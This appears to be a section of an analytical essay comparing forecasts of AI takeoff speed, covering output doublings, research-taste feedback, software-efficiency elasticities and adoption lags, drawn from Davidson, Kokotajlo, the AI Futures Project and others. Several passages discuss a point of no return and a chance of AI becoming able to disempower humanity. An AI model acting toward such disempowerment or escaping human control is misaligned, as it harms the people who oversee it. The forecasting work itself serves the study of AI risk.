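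The takeoff these medians describe lasts about three years by Davidson's measure and is close to the border between slow and fast by Christiano's. If growth moves smoothly between the dates in the table, output first completes a four-year doubling about 19 months before full automation and a one-year doubling about 10 months before. The four-year doubling ends after the one-year doubling begins but before it ends, so takeoff is slow on one reading of Christiano's definition and fast on a stricter one. This calculation is rough because Davidson took each median separately, so they may not all occur in any single simulation.

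### Is world output a good measure of takeoff?

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that economic growth is the wrong thing for forecasters to watch. He was concerned with the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to prevent a disaster caused by AI. He thought this point could come well before or well after growth accelerates, but would probably come before. An AI that was extremely good at persuasion or AI research might settle the outcome while it still contributed little to economic output.

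Comments under the essay compared this with economic history. One held that by 1700, when growth first appeared to be taking off, the point of no return had already passed. Another rescaled that history to modern speeds, so that American output would double in 15 years and then again in seven. An observer would conclude only at the end of the second doubling that the economy might be entering a faster mode of growth.

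A reader of Christiano's essay raised a separate problem, which is that a thousandfold difference in what AI can do would hardly change measured output. Suppose half of what people buy becomes ten times cheaper and the price of the other half stays the same. The whole basket then costs 55 percent of what it did. If the first half becomes 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket costs about 50 percent. Weak links hold back growth in Jones and Tonetti's model for the same reason.

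Christiano's 2018 essay supports using output by treating rapid growth as a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantages. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* gives similar reasons for keeping output as one measure. Growth is already well measured, and it should stay flat or decline without AI, so economists could reasonably attribute a sharp acceleration to AI if they saw no other cause. Measures of ability such as "20 percent of cognitive tasks" are much harder to track, and Davidson admits that they might be artefacts of a growth model.

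Forecasters who extrapolate output can also describe acceleration without choosing a start and an end, by comparing how long successive doublings take. If four doublings take 24, eight, two and one years, the last three take a third, a quarter and half as long as the one before. Davidson called the acceleration fast if a doubling takes at most a quarter as long as the one before, and slow if it takes at least half as long. In Roodman's data since 3000 BCE, no doubling took much less than 40 percent as long as the one before. Davidson's best guess was that a couple of doublings would take only a third or a quarter as long, which would be more abrupt than anything in that record.

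He still relied mainly on abilities, because output can lag far behind them. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years. He expected its actual use to take around ten years to grow from 20 percent of tasks to more than 95 percent, provided that people keep control of AI. He also gave a roughly 15 percent chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity while still adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy.

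That figure is a personal judgement, which Davidson called especially fragile. But even a modest chance is a strong reason not to use output as a warning sign. Output is still the better measure for someone who wants to know when wages, tax revenue or living standards will change, because a forecast of AI's abilities would be off by several years for that purpose.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

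The AI Futures Project's model divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder. In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from their results. At that point people no longer contribute to AI research. In the third stage, AI keeps improving itself until it reaches superintelligence and eventually the limits of intelligence.

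Research taste drives the later stages because coding stops being the constraint. Once AI can write any experiment almost immediately, the company has more experiments waiting than its chips can run. Speeding up coding further then adds little, while an AI that chooses better experiments gets more out of the same chips.

Better taste speeds up research, which improves taste again, but good ideas also get harder to find. The model compares these two effects by calculating how long each doubling of the research speed-up would take if only taste improved. In AI 2027, each doubling took about 30 percent less time than the one before. With Lifland's median settings in the December 2025 model, each doubling takes 20 percent more time than the one before.

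If the first doubling takes two months, ten doublings take six and a half months at AI 2027's ratio and more than four years at the newer one. The full model is less extreme, because chips and coding improve at the same time. Lifland was very unsure of the ratio. In 38 percent of his simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in 17 percent, doubling times shrink at least as quickly as in AI 2027.

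| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Lifland's model | After his adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than three years | 43% | 60% |

He raised the probabilities mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the rest of the economy. He also expected companies with abundant AI labour to turn to research that needs fewer chips.

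In August 2026 the group changed its model to allow for the time needed to retrain an AI model after someone finds a better algorithm, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves, which makes takeoff faster. He did so after seeing an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research questions that have checkable answers. Much of a researcher's judgement concerns questions without such answers, so this evidence only partly supports his change.

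Kokotajlo trusts the model less on how fast takeoff will be than on when it will happen. In December 2025 he thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any parameter.

### Can better software sustain its own acceleration?

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the feedback differently in 2025. They looked mainly at how quickly AI software has become more efficient, needing less computing for the same performance, and expressed the gains as numbers of additional workers. The AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural unit, since a thousand mediocre researchers can't necessarily replace one excellent one.

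Davidson's 2023 model calculates takeoff speed from software efficiency. He estimated that each doubling of cumulative research effort had produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI workers that the same chips can run. The next doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by only 74 percent, while the workforce has grown by 100 percent, so each doubling of efficiency takes 13 percent less time than the last. If each doubling of effort produced less than one doubling of efficiency, progress would slow down instead.

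Davidson thought software would more likely than not accelerate in this way after AI reached human level. He expected AI labour to increase research effort more than tenfold and the first doubling of efficiency to take a month or less. He therefore thought superintelligence would probably follow within a year unless people deliberately slowed down.

Erdil objects that extra AI workers don't bring extra chips or real-world data. If the number of researchers grows a hundredfold and they share the same chips, each has a hundredth as much computing power. If experiments are essential, past data may also exaggerate what labour achieved, because companies' chips and staff grew together and it is hard to tell which produced the progress.

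Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put both views into one framework. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of human researchers and chips stopped growing. The answer depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 percent change in another:

*total feedback = effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries + (effect of algorithms on AI's abilities × effect of those abilities on new discoveries)*

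Acceleration sustains itself if the total is above one. Suppose the first effect is 0.4, because earlier discoveries help but the easy ones are gone, and a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises AI's abilities by 0.5 percent. If 1 percent more ability produces 1 percent more discoveries, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, and progress gradually slows. If it produces 1.4 percent more, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.1, and progress speeds up. In these terms, Erdil's objection is that the effect of ability on discoveries will shrink as chips and data run short.

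Automating all AI research is therefore not enough for an explosion. Even if AI replaced every researcher, each discovery could take more work than the last one saved. A total above one may also fall below it, because the effects can weaken as AI improves, and progress would then speed up only for a while.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent, which means doubling it at least every five points. They put the actual gain since the first coding agents appeared at about 9 percent per point, or a doubling about every eight points, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

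The worked trajectory also fails this test. Its research speed-up rises from 2 to 100, but each index point adds only about 3.5 percent at the start and 7 percent near the end. A rising speed-up is not by itself evidence that the process could continue without more chips and people, even if it looks explosive on a graph.

The 9 percent estimate is fragile because engineers may overstate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues stress that both the data and the model are uncertain. They also found ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

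In an investigation of Anthropic published two months later, METR attributed most of a near-doubling in the company's progress to AI, which adds to the evidence that the feedback is getting stronger. But AI can speed up progress a good deal while the total feedback is still below one. Anthropic's chips and staff also kept growing during that period, so we can't tell from its results what would have happened without that growth. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that feedback is negligible than against Erdil's claim that it will run into limits.

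The two sides also disagree about data. Cunningham and colleagues cite some research suggesting that most algorithmic improvements act like extra training data. If so, a shortage of data would be less of an obstacle than Erdil expects. But algorithmic progress has historically depended on ever larger amounts of computing, and electricity or capital may limit that growth. AI might also improve quickly at optimising AI systems without getting much better at other work. A measure of research productivity would then show a fast takeoff even though a measure of general ability would not.

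### How much is unit and how much is feedback?

Davidson's work makes it possible to change the unit and the feedback separately.

| What changes | Estimated length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Feedback from automation, switched off or on | about 12 years or 5 years |
| Tasks counted: the whole economy or AI research alone | 2.9 years or 4.3 years |
| What AI could do or what people actually use it for | about 3 years or 10 years |

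The feedback shortens takeoff by a factor of 2.4. Counting research tasks instead of all tasks lengthens it by half, because by the time AI can do 20 percent of the economy's tasks, it has probably already automated a larger share of research. Measuring what AI is actually used for instead of what it can do more than triples the length of takeoff. This last comparison rests on Davidson's judgement and reflects real delays in adoption as well as the change of unit. Still, two forecasters who both accepted his model could predict takeoffs of three and ten years because one measured AI's abilities and the other measured its use.

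Erdil and the AI Futures Project still disagree after conversion because they expect effective compute to grow differently. In the worked trajectory, AI takes 27 months to get from 99 to 99.9 percent of research tasks, with effective compute growing 13-fold a year however much research AI automates. Suppose instead that algorithms contribute fivefold annual growth and chips 2.6-fold, as Kwa assumes, and that the extra research labour makes algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. The same step then takes 14 months. If algorithms improve ten times as fast, it takes four months, unless further discoveries get harder to find.
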